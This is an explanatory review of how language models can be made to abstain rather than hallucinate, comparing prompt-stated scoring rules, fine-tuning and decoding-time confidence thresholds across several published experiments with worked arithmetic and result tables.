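# Getting language models to abstain: stated incentives in the prompt, fine-tuning, and decoding-time uncertainty compared

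## What must a model decide before it answers or abstains?

A language model abstains when it declines to answer, for example by replying "I don't know", because it may be wrong. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that learn from a vast body of text to predict the next word, and they write their replies one word at a time. A model can write fluently without knowing the facts. When it lacks a fact, it often supplies something of the right form anyway, such as a made-up date or name. Researchers call such a plausible falsehood a hallucination.

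A developer can get a model to abstain in three ways: state in the prompt the score for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention; train the model to abstain; or use extra computation at answer time to measure the model's uncertainty and withhold doubtful answers. Declining a harmful request is a separate matter, since the model may know the answer, although the survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues) treats both as abstention.

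### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. All three gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. One said "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another gave the name of an investment fund, and the third said "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

Some ignorance is unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting where facts follow no pattern, a model after its first round of training will hallucinate at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It will seldom get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times.

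Later stages of training could still teach a model to abstain when it has gaps in its knowledge, but the way developers grade models discourages this. Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of all questions that the model gets right, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A guess therefore never scores worse than an abstention, and on average it scores better because it has some chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a birthday that the model does not know, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct.

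On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Accuracy alone therefore ranks the older model first, despite its much higher error rate.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench's grading guide may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose data, algorithms and finished models, so a technique that avoids many wrong answers but loses a few correct ones appears to make a model worse. The proof that guessing is the best strategy under accuracy grading is sound. The claim that grading made present models guess is plausible,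 but it rests on how the industry works rather than on an experiment.

### The scoring rule and its threshold

The usual remedy is to charge for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's best answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p)L

and the score from abstaining is 0. Answering pays when p − (1 − p)L > 0, which rearranges to p(1 + L) > L, and so to

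p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

At L = 3, the threshold t is 0.75. If a model has a 70% chance of being correct, its expected score for answering is 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. If the chance is 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.2, so it should answer.

The rule has a second form, which rewards abstentions instead of penalising errors. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention t, and a wrong answer 0. Answering earns p on average and abstaining always earns t, so the model should answer when p exceeds t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives the first form, in which a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), which equals −L. This rescaling doesn't change when the model should answer. Penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 correspond to thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. When L = 0, the score is ordinary accuracy, and a model should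 always answer.

Examiners have long used penalties like these, but benchmark designers have mostly applied them without showing the model the rule. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule next to the question, which they call an "open rubric", and tried this on four frontier models. The right size of the penalty L depends on the use, since an invented load limit for an elevator could do far more harm than an invented expansion of an acronym. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Every positive L fits that ranking, so the ranking alone allows any threshold t between 0 and 1.

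The choice of penalty L can change which model ranks first. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall from a company that ranks models, reports a net score equivalent to L = 1. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54 against 46 for Fable 5.1. The published rates imply that Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly and Carbon about 5%. At those rates, Fable 5.1 would lead if the penalty were below roughly half a point, and Carbon would lead if it were higher. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* reports that the company's overall index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to the rate of avoiding hallucination.

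C. K. Chow set out this decision rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. Chow used penalties instead of points, with 0 for a correct classification, 1 for an error, and c for a rejection. The system should classify only if p exceeds 1 − c, so t = 1 − c, and a rejection penalty of 0.25 gives the same threshold as L = 3. Hu explains in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) that Chow assumed a higher penalty for an error than for a rejection, and a higher penalty for a rejection than for a correct classification. OpenAI's guidelines rank the three outcomes in the same order. Chow also gave every error the same penalty, as a single L does. Hu's more general version lets the penalties differ, and each class then needs its own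 threshold.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that to apply Chow's rule, a system needs to know only whether p is above or below the threshold. If c is 0.2, for example, a p of 0.88 and a p of 0.96 lead to the same decision. But the rule assumes that p is the true probability, and a real system has only an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors.

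### Three requirements, and where each approach meets them

Good abstention needs three things, each of which can fail separately. First, abstaining has to be an available reply, which it isn't on a multiple-choice test with no "I don't know" option. Even when the prompt allows it, a model whose training has discouraged such replies may rarely abstain. Second, the model, or the system around it, needs a usable estimate of its chance of being correct. Third, it has to compare that estimate with the threshold for answering and follow the result. A model might have a good internal estimate but disregard it, answering when its estimated chance of being correct is 60% and the rule requires 75%. Or it might apply the rule faithfully to a worthless estimate. Either failure can produce a wrong answer when the model should have abstained, and the wrong answer alone isn't enough to tell which failure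 occurred.

When the prompt states a scoring rule, the model makes both the estimate and the comparison as it writes its reply. The prompt explicitly offers abstention and gives either the threshold or the L from which the model can work it out. The weights (the numbers inside the network that training sets) stay the same, and no outside program checks the decision. The person writing the prompt can change L from one question to the next.

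Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen examples or rewards, puts the estimate and the comparison into the weights. For example, a developer can replace the model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and train on the result. The model may then abstain without being told to. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) would class this as an integrated rejector, a single model with rejection as one of its possible outputs. Training can then improve answering and abstaining together, but the developer needs detailed knowledge of the model and perhaps a new training algorithm. The examples or rewards implicitly set the threshold, so changing it may require training the model again.

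Decoding is the stage at which a model turns its predictions into text. Decoding-time methods leave the model unchanged and add a procedure around it. A program might sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they agree, or prompt the model to judge whether a proposed answer is correct and record the probability it assigns to the word "True". Both methods produce a confidence score, and the program releases the answer only if the score exceeds a threshold. Ordinary code makes this comparison, so it can't fail the way a model can when following an instruction. Hendrickx and colleagues call this a dependent rejector. It can be added to an existing model, but it is only as good as the confidence score it relies on.

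### Measuring abstention

Two quantities describe any system that may abstain. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), treat the two as a trade-off. A system can usually lower its risk by answering fewer questions, and a risk-coverage curve shows the risk at each level of coverage.

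Utility combines them into the average score under the rule in force:

utility = (correct answers − L × wrong answers) / all questions.

A system that always abstains has a utility of zero, which is the baseline to beat. At L = 1, the SimpleQA figures above imply a utility of −0.51 for o4-mini and −0.04 for gpt-5-thinking-mini, so abstaining on all 4,326 questions would have scored higher than either model did.

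Selective risk alone can easily make a model look better than it is. The table compares three ways of using a model whose best guesses are right on nine of ten questions, with a penalty of L = 3.

| System | Coverage | Selective risk | Utility | Forced answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100% | 10% | 0.6 | none needed |
| Answers only the four easiest | 40% | 0% | 0.4 | 5 of 6 |
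| Abstains only on the one it would miss | 90% | 0% | 0.9 | 0 of 1 |

The second system reduced its selective risk to zero only by answering fewer questions, and its utility is lower than if it had never abstained. The third system has the same selective risk, but it shows real selective abstention because it abstains on the question it would have got wrong.

The last column distinguishes the two. A forced answer is the best guess a tester demands from a model after it has abstained. The second system gets five of its six forced answers right, or 83%, which is above the 75% threshold, so abstaining on those six questions lost it 5 − 3 = 2 points. If fewer than 75% had been right, abstaining on all six would have scored better than answering all six, though with a sharper estimate the system might still have found some worth attempting.

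Kalai and colleagues report something close to this check. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of SimpleQA questions right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, the unanswered share fell to 1.5%, correct answers rose to 21.8% and wrong ones to 76.7%. So about 62 extra answers per hundred questions added fewer than six correct ones, a success rate of around 9%. This figure is approximate because the runs were separate, but most of the abstentions were clearly warranted. Under any serious penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini should have abstained even more often, since more than half of the answers it gave in the first run were wrong.

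One measure of the estimate's quality is calibration, the agreement between the probabilities a system gives and how often its answers are correct. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Calibration does not measure knowledge. As Kalai and colleagues note, a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that answers every question correctly with 0% confidence has the largest error possible.

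In the other sense, ranking, a score is good if correct answers tend to receive higher values than wrong ones, whatever the values are. A model that assigns 99% to every correct answer and 95% to every wrong one ranks perfectly, yet it would never abstain at a threshold of 75%. A model can also be perfectly calibrated by giving 60% on every question and being right 60% of the time, but its scores then don't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

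Whether a system needs an accurate probability of being correct, or only a score that ranks questions by risk of error, depends on who sets the cut-off for answering. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) compared three ways of posing the problem: fix a penalty for abstaining, fix a maximum selective risk and answer as much as possible, or fix a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible. They proved that all three lead to the same strategy, which is to rank inputs by their risk of error and answer those below a cut-off. A score that only gets the ranking right is enough for this, provided that someone tunes the cut-off on questions with known answers. An operator who runs a procedure around the model can do that tuning, and can correct for a model that is overconfident throughout. A model told in its prompt that errors lose 3 points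 must instead estimate for itself whether its chance of being correct is above 75%.

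## Does a model follow a penalty stated in its prompt?

Researchers can test whether a model follows a stated scoring rule by asking it the same questions, changing only the penalty in the prompt, and counting the abstentions. The threshold t rises with the penalty L, so a model that follows the rule should answer fewer questions at L = 25 than at L = 1, unless it is nearly certain of every answer.

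### Penalties of up to 100 points

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, ran this test on 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. They used penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100, plus a control prompt that mentioned no penalty. The questions came from GSM8K (1,319 school-level maths problems), MedQA (1,273 questions from medical licensing exams) and GPQA (448 graduate-level science questions). Every prompt offered "I don't know" as a reply and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The penalty prompts also gave the points for each outcome and told the model to maximise its expected reward.

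The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, and raising the penalty made little difference. On MedQA, no model abstained in about 70,000 replies, although the models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. With a penalty of L = 25, a model that answers every question and gets 6% wrong averages 0.94 − 25 × 0.06 = −0.56 points per question, so it would score higher by abstaining on every question.

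Low abstention is sometimes reasonable. Accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 85% to 96%, and a model that is right 90% of the time earns 0.8 points per question at L = 1 by answering everything. Doing the same at L = 100 is a mistake because it loses 9.1 points per question.

On GPQA, by contrast, where the models answered only 24% to 74% of questions correctly, some did respond to the penalty. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of questions with no stated penalty and on 20.8% at L = 100, while DeepSeek-V3 went from 1.6% to 10.9%. Both still abstained far too rarely for a rule that requires a 99% chance of being correct before answering.

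Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked models to give a number for their confidence in each answer. Their test, RiskEval, covered ten models and penalties of up to 100, using questions from GSM8K, the Diamond subset of GPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. Abstention stayed nearly flat as the penalty rose. Stated confidence did too, as it should, because a penalty doesn't change whether an answer is right. The models therefore didn't act on their confidence estimates, even though the estimates didn't get worse as the penalty rose.

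Wang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if a program had withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below t. The table gives some of the results on HLE. The scores are utilities divided by 1 + L and averaged over penalties of 10 or more, so at L = 10 a score of −0.537 would mean a loss of about 5.9 points per question.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Score from its own decisions | Score with the threshold applied afterwards |
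|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning version | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

All ten models improved, some by a lot, but none scored above zero, so always abstaining would still have beaten them all. The scores stayed low because the models' stated confidence was far too high. GPT-5-mini's differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 58 percentage points. At these penalties the program releases an answer only if the model's stated confidence is at least 91%, and too many of the released answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful uncertainty estimates but fail to use them. On HLE that is only half right, because the estimates reduced losses but didn't bring any model's score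 above zero. The evidence is stronger on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-5-mini's score, averaged over all penalties, rose from 0.252 to 0.320.

Wang and colleagues' first prompt asked each model for its "best answer", which may have discouraged abstaining. They tried a second version that told the model to use its confidence and to abstain if it wasn't confident enough, but the results barely changed. They also concede that the confidence a model states may not be what drives its decision.

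### Where abstention does rise

Two other experiments found a clearer response to stated penalties. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave GPQA questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro under six combinations of reward and penalty. At one extreme, wrong answers carried no penalty. At the other, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the models should have abstained every time. From the first extreme to the second, abstentions rose from 2% to 42% for Claude, from 1% to 7% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 6% for Gemini.

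The models also sometimes abstained when guessing was the better choice. With 8 points for a correct answer and a loss of 1 for a wrong one, even a blind guess among four options earns 1.25 points on average, yet the models abstained on 3% to 6% of questions.

The models could usually do the arithmetic when the task was a simple gamble. Wu and colleagues replaced the science questions with four closed boxes, one containing a prize, and kept the same points at stake. The models declined to open a box 93% to 99% of the time when opening one wouldn't gain points on average, and at most 8% of the time when it would. Wu and colleagues also read 100 replies to each task and found that the models had calculated an expected value in 95 of the box replies but only 4 of the GPQA replies. In one GPQA reply, a model put its confidence at 95% but declined to answer at L = 8, reasoning that the possible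 loss outweighed the gain. Its expected score from answering was 0.95 − 8 × 0.05 = +0.55.

So these models could apply the rule, but mostly didn't when they also had to solve a question. The next section describes how splitting the task into separate steps exploits this. Stating the stakes still helped a little. Across six models, it raised the average GPQA score at L = 8 from −3.66 to −3.47, while a model that never answers would score 0.

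Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, stated a confidence threshold in the prompt instead of point values. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple choice with four options. The prompt told the model to judge privately its chance of being correct, answer if that chance exceeded the threshold, and otherwise output "5", which meant asking a better-informed model for advice. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next 80B.

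Abstention rose with the threshold and also depended on the model's confidence. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence in an earlier run without the abstention option, using the probability the model gave to its chosen answer, corrected for overconfidence. When they fitted a statistical model to GPT-4o's decisions, confidence and the stated threshold had about equal influence, as one would expect if GPT-4o compares the two.

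But GPT-4o didn't compare its confidence with the threshold as instructed. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%, where a model following the instruction would always have answered. It also gave its confidence too much weight. A one-point rise in confidence offset a 1.8-point rise in the threshold, when it should have offset a one-point rise. The corresponding figures for the other models were 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma.

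A further experiment on Gemma shows that confidence causally affects abstention. Kumaran and colleagues found a direction in the network's internal activity that separates high-confidence from low-confidence questions, and shifted the activity along it as the model ran. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence. The prompt invited abstention without giving a confidence threshold, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model follows a stated one.

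### Naming the reply and changing the number

When a model abstains more under a stated rule, the increase could come from the number in the rule or from the mention of abstaining. Moon (2026) separated these two effects in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The study tested four small open models (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B), each at three stages of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, for a total of 12 versions.

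The plain prompt used Kalai and colleagues' wording, under which the model should abstain if its chance of being correct is below t, and an abstention earns t. A second prompt added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." Moon tested both prompts with each of three thresholds, and with no rule, on 500 short factual questions. The table gives the average abstention rate of the 12 versions.

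| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the line at t = 0.75 raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but it lowered it by 5.5 percentage points without the line and by 0.8 points with it. The 92% abstention at t = 0.9 with the line is therefore not evidence that these models respond to a strict threshold, since they abstained about as often at t = 0.5.

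Moon gives two reasons to doubt that abstention didn't rise only because it was already at 93% with the line. Without the line, abstention had plenty of room to rise and still didn't. In four other open models, abstention with the line stayed between 38% and 66%, and the higher threshold added at most 3.4 points.

The line both names the abstention reply and forbids any other text. Moon tried to separate the two effects at t = 0.75. Asking for a short reply cut abstention to 9%, while inviting the model to say "I don't know", with no threshold, raised it to 55%. Naming the reply therefore seems to be what raises abstention, though the two tests don't establish how the parts interact.

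The flat 91% to 93% could be rational if a model estimated its chance of being correct at below 50% on nearly every question. For example, the finished version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at t = 0.5. Its forced answers to those were right only 32% of the time, so declining them as a group made sense. But some were well worth answering, and the model failed to pick them out. On average over the 12 versions, a corrected confidence score selected 46% of the questions to answer at this threshold, and those answers were right 71% of the time.

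The plain rule did worse. At t = 0.75, on a larger set of 1,000 questions, all 12 versions had negative utility, from −0.23 to −1.08. Poor estimates alone could cause that, so Moon needed tests that don't depend on how good the estimates are.

### Two tests of rule-following

The first check is for contradictions. Suppose a model declines a question at t = 0.75 but answers it at t = 0.9. Under the rule, declining implies that the model's estimated chance of being correct is at most 75%, while answering implies that it is above 90%. No fixed estimate can satisfy both, whether or not it is accurate. As t rises, a model that follows the rule can switch from answering to abstaining, but not back. The check requires neither an answer key nor access to the model's probabilities.

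Moon applied it to the plain rule, at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. The model made contradictory decisions on 1.4% to 40.1% of the questions, depending on its version, with an average of 13.5%. With the "I abstain" line, over three thresholds, the range was 0.2% to 7.6%. A model that always abstains never contradicts itself, so a low share isn't evidence that the model followed the penalty.

The check relies on a fixed estimate of confidence, but a strict threshold in the prompt might itself make a model more or less sure of its answer. Chance variation could also produce some reversals. The counts also depend on what qualifies as an abstention. Moon's main grader, another language model, judged each reply by its content, and many of the replies it counted as abstentions didn't explicitly say that the model was abstaining. When Moon counted only replies that said so in the first sentence,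 contradictions occurred on 32% to 54% of questions for OLMo 3 and at most 2.3% for other models.

In the second test, Moon showed the model its own earlier answer to each of 50 questions, stated the probability that the answer was correct, added the scoring rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The model only had to compare two numbers in the prompt, without estimating its own confidence.

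At stated probabilities of 60, 70, 80 and 85%, a model following the rule should answer when t = 0.5 and abstain when t = 0.9. At the other stated probabilities, 20, 40 and 95%, it should do the same thing under both thresholds. Moon measured how far the probability of answering fell from t = 0.5 to t = 0.9 in the first group, then subtracted the fall in the second group, where there should be none. The resulting score is 1 for a model that applies the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold, and the 12 versions averaged 0.037.

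The models may be failing to compare the stated probability with the threshold, or they may not be relying fully on the stated probability. The second explanation may partly apply to Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, whose decisions depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability. OLMo 3 relied heavily on the stated probability and still hardly responded to the threshold, which suggests a problem with the comparison itself. When Moon removed the question and the answer and left only an abstract quiz with a candidate answer, the average rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 versions reached 0.30 to 0.51. This matches what Wu and colleagues saw with the boxes, where the rule was also easier to apply without a question attached.

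Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 (14B), did better with the question present, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, though on only 20 questions. But when they had to decide whether to give their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. A model can therefore respond to a threshold when it is given the probability, yet fail to do so when it must estimate the probability itself.

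### Why the experiments disagree

Three of these studies tested GPT-4o, which makes the disagreement easy to see. The 47% in the last row is Moon's figure for the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues.

| Experiment | Questions | Threshold t | GPT-4o abstained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues | MedQA | 0.99 | 0% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | GPQA | 0.99 | 21% |
| Wu and colleagues | GPQA | 0.89 | 6% |
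| Kumaran and colleagues | SimpleQA, four options | 0.10 | 47% |

GPT-4o abstained most often at the lowest threshold, where the rule requires the least abstention. With four options, the most likely one has at least a 25% chance of being correct, so a model should never abstain at a threshold of 10%. The threshold was not the main influence on these abstention rates.

One possible explanation is the kind of question. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, which a model either knows or doesn't. GSM8K and much of GPQA require reasoning, which nearly always produces some answer. Mohamadi and colleagues give an example in which DeepSeek-V3, facing a penalty of 5, noted that a problem was ambiguous and wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but then gave a wrong number. Difficulty alone can't be the explanation, because RiskEval found that models barely responded to the penalty on HLE, the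 hardest set.

The experiments differed in both the kind of question and the form of the reply. Mohamadi and colleagues and Wu and colleagues asked for reasoning first, whereas Kumaran and colleagues allowed only a single digit and Moon's extra line allowed only an answer or "I abstain". The high abstention rates come from the experiments with short replies to factual questions. None of these experiments varied question type and reply form separately, so we can't tell which matters more.

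Naming the abstention reply was decisive in Moon's tests of small models, but it isn't always enough. Mohamadi and colleagues offered "I don't know" as a lettered option on MedQA, and no model chose it. RiskEval is another counterexample, since its prompts also named the reply.

The experiments also expressed the stakes differently. Mohamadi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues stated a penalty and left the model to derive t, while Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold itself. This difference should matter if deriving t is the hard part, but it mattered little in Moon's models. Rewriting the rule as a loss of 3 points per error gave 24% abstention, against 20% for the original. Rewarding abstention may also work better than penalizing errors. Moon cites an experiment called I-CALM that found this, but his own prompts rewarded abstention, and increasing the reward had almost no effect.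 He suggests that the presence of a reward may matter more than its size.

Size probably plays some part, though larger models don't always respond more. In three model families, the larger model responded more to the threshold in Moon's test with supplied probabilities. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, though they too scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, while none of the four finished models that Moon ran on similar questions abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75. But the models in RiskEval hardly responded, even though most were much larger than Moon's.

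*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) reports a test of 31 models under the negative marking used in school exams, where a wrong answer to a question with n options loses 1/(n − 1) points. Strong GPT-5 models rarely abstained, while Cohere's older Command-R+ often did. The GPT-5 models were right to answer, because this penalty sets the confidence threshold t at 1/n, the chance of guessing correctly at random, so a model never raises its expected score by abstaining.

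*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 maths questions, so that abstaining was the only right reply, and varied the stated penalty for choosing a wrong option. The size of the penalty made little difference on questions that each model had reliably solved when the correct option was present. GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of these questions at penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 points, and the rates for five other models were about as steady.

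This result doesn't show that models ignore penalties, because a correct answer was worth 4 points, so the three penalties correspond to confidence thresholds of only 0.11, 0.20 and 0.33. A model should abstain at all three if it detects that the correct answer is missing, and answer at all three if it is fairly sure of a wrong option. A warning that there might be no valid option did reduce errors. With the penalty held at 1 point, Gemini 3 Flash chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time when the prompt gave only the scoring, and 9.1% when it included the warning.

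### Can a prompt override training?

Mohamadi and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from their sweep. Thousands of training steps have rewarded any answer over no answer, they argue, and prompts cannot override that, so effective abstention has to come from training. (They go on to train models with a penalty for errors, which a later section covers.)

This is false as a claim about abstention in general. In their own results, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% to 21% on GPQA, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose even more, to 42%, in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. Moon raised the average from 20% to 91% by adding a single line to the prompt, without changing any weights. Gemma 3 27B is perhaps the clearest case. With the prompt that worked on GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then generated 20 paraphrases of that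 prompt, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. Testing only the first wording would have wrongly suggested that prompts cannot change how often Gemma abstains.

The explanation is also less certain than the observation, because the sweep compared different models rather than the same model before and after the training that supposedly removed its willingness to abstain. Moon did compare stages of training, and under the plain rule at t = 0.75, OLMo 3's abstention rate rose from 48% after the first stage to 70% after the second. This result comes from one small model, but it shows that training of this kind doesn't always make models answer more.

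Prompts can change how much a model abstains, and in several experiments the change was very large. But stating a larger penalty has not made any of these models abstain as much as the penalty requires. DeepSeek-V3 came closest in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, where it gave its confidence and the threshold nearly the right relative weights. In that experiment, it was told the threshold explicitly and had four options to choose from. The same model hardly responded to penalties on GSM8K.

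These results come from models that are no longer the newest. The large commercial models in the sweeps by Mohamadi, Wang, Kumaran and Wu and their colleagues date from 2024 and 2025, and Moon's are small open models. Kim and Jung included the more recent Claude Sonnet 5, which chose a wrong option on 19% of the questions it could reliably solve, but they used only one penalty, so their result doesn't show whether the model responds to the size of the penalty. The near-zero abstention rates in particular may not hold for newer models. Gemini 4 Carbon's published scores on AA-Omniscience, the factual test described earlier, imply that it left roughly a third of the questions unanswered. But as Moon's experiment shows, a high abstention rate doesn't reveal whether changing L would change a model's decisions.

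## Which prompt wording makes abstention selective?

A prompt that makes a model abstain more is useful only if the extra abstentions fall on questions the model would have got wrong. The simplest wording gives the model permission to abstain. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models to say "I don't know" if they truly didn't know, without giving a scoring rule, and tested them on PopQA, a set of 14,267 short factual questions. When the prompt didn't mention abstaining, Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, answered 96% of the questions and got about a third of those right. With permission to abstain, it answered 0.2%, so it lost nearly all of its correct answers.

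Permission to abstain had a less extreme effect on other models. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 hard factual questions, GPT-5 mini answered 16% of the questions when it was allowed to abstain. It withheld three quarters of the answers it would have got right, and 82% of the answers it gave were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite abstained more selectively, withholding 43% of its errors and keeping 75% of its correct answers.

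### The three parts of I-CALM

I-CALM, which Zong and colleagues released in April 2026 and later revised, is the best-developed method that relies on the prompt alone. It keeps the permission to abstain and adds three things:

- a request for verbal confidence, as a number between 0 and 1
- the payoffs, which are +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know"
- five norms, which tell the model to be truthful, to treat all topics with respect and humility, to assume nothing without evidence, to take responsibility for its words and their consequences, and to honour reason, clarity and understanding.

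The test has two stages. In the first, the model either answers and states its confidence, or says "I don't know". If it abstains, it must then answer anyway and state its confidence, but neither this answer nor its stated confidence affects the payoff.

Zong and colleagues summarise the result in a score, J:

J = share of errors withheld + share of correct answers kept − 1.

An error here is any question the model answers incorrectly, including when it is forced to answer. With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 63.6% of its errors and kept 80.8% of its correct answers, so J was 0.636 + 0.808 − 1 = 0.444. J is 1 for perfect selection and about 0 for a model that always answers, always abstains or abstains at random.

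At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 mini answered 96.5% of PopQA questions when the prompt only asked the question, and 52% of its answers were wrong. With I-CALM, it answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. When Zong and colleagues also counted forced answers, the error rate was about 55% with or without the norms, so the norms changed which answers the model gave rather than how many questions it could answer correctly.

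### Comparison with a cut-off on stated confidence

A program can also select which answers to release. Zong and colleagues asked for verbal confidence in a prompt without payoffs or norms, then ranked all the answers and guesses by that confidence. They released the most confident ones until the share of questions answered matched I-CALM's, so the methods differed only in which questions they answered.

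| Model | Questions | Coverage | J with the cut-off | J with I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | PopQA | 56% | about 0.48 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 mini | SimpleQA Verified | 74% | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | PopQA | 71% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | SimpleQA Verified | 83% | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | PopQA | 45% | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | SimpleQA Verified | 48% | 0.06 | 0.27 |

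I-CALM's average advantage on PopQA is about 29%, but most of that comes from Llama, where J rose by 78%. J rose by 16% for Gemini and fell by about 8% for GPT-5 mini. For GPT-5 mini, the payoffs and norms were worse than applying a cut-off to the model's stated confidence, and much worse on the harder questions.

Zong and colleagues also tried a cut-off on token probabilities, the probabilities the model gives to the pieces of text in its answer. They tested this only on Llama, because the other two models don't expose those probabilities. It gave a J of 0.15 on PopQA, well below both other methods. Bare permission gave Llama a J of 0.01 on PopQA. But on SimpleQA Verified, bare permission gave Gemini a J of 0.18, about twice that of I-CALM, so the longer prompt isn't always better than even the simplest alternative.

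### Removing one part at a time

Zong and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, removing each part of the prompt in turn. The last column of the table below is the average score under payoffs of +1, −1 and +0.4, calculated from the coverage and error rates.

| Prompt | Coverage | Selective risk | J | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 | 0.20 |
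| Without verbal confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Without norms | 69% | 42% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | none | 0 | 0.40 |

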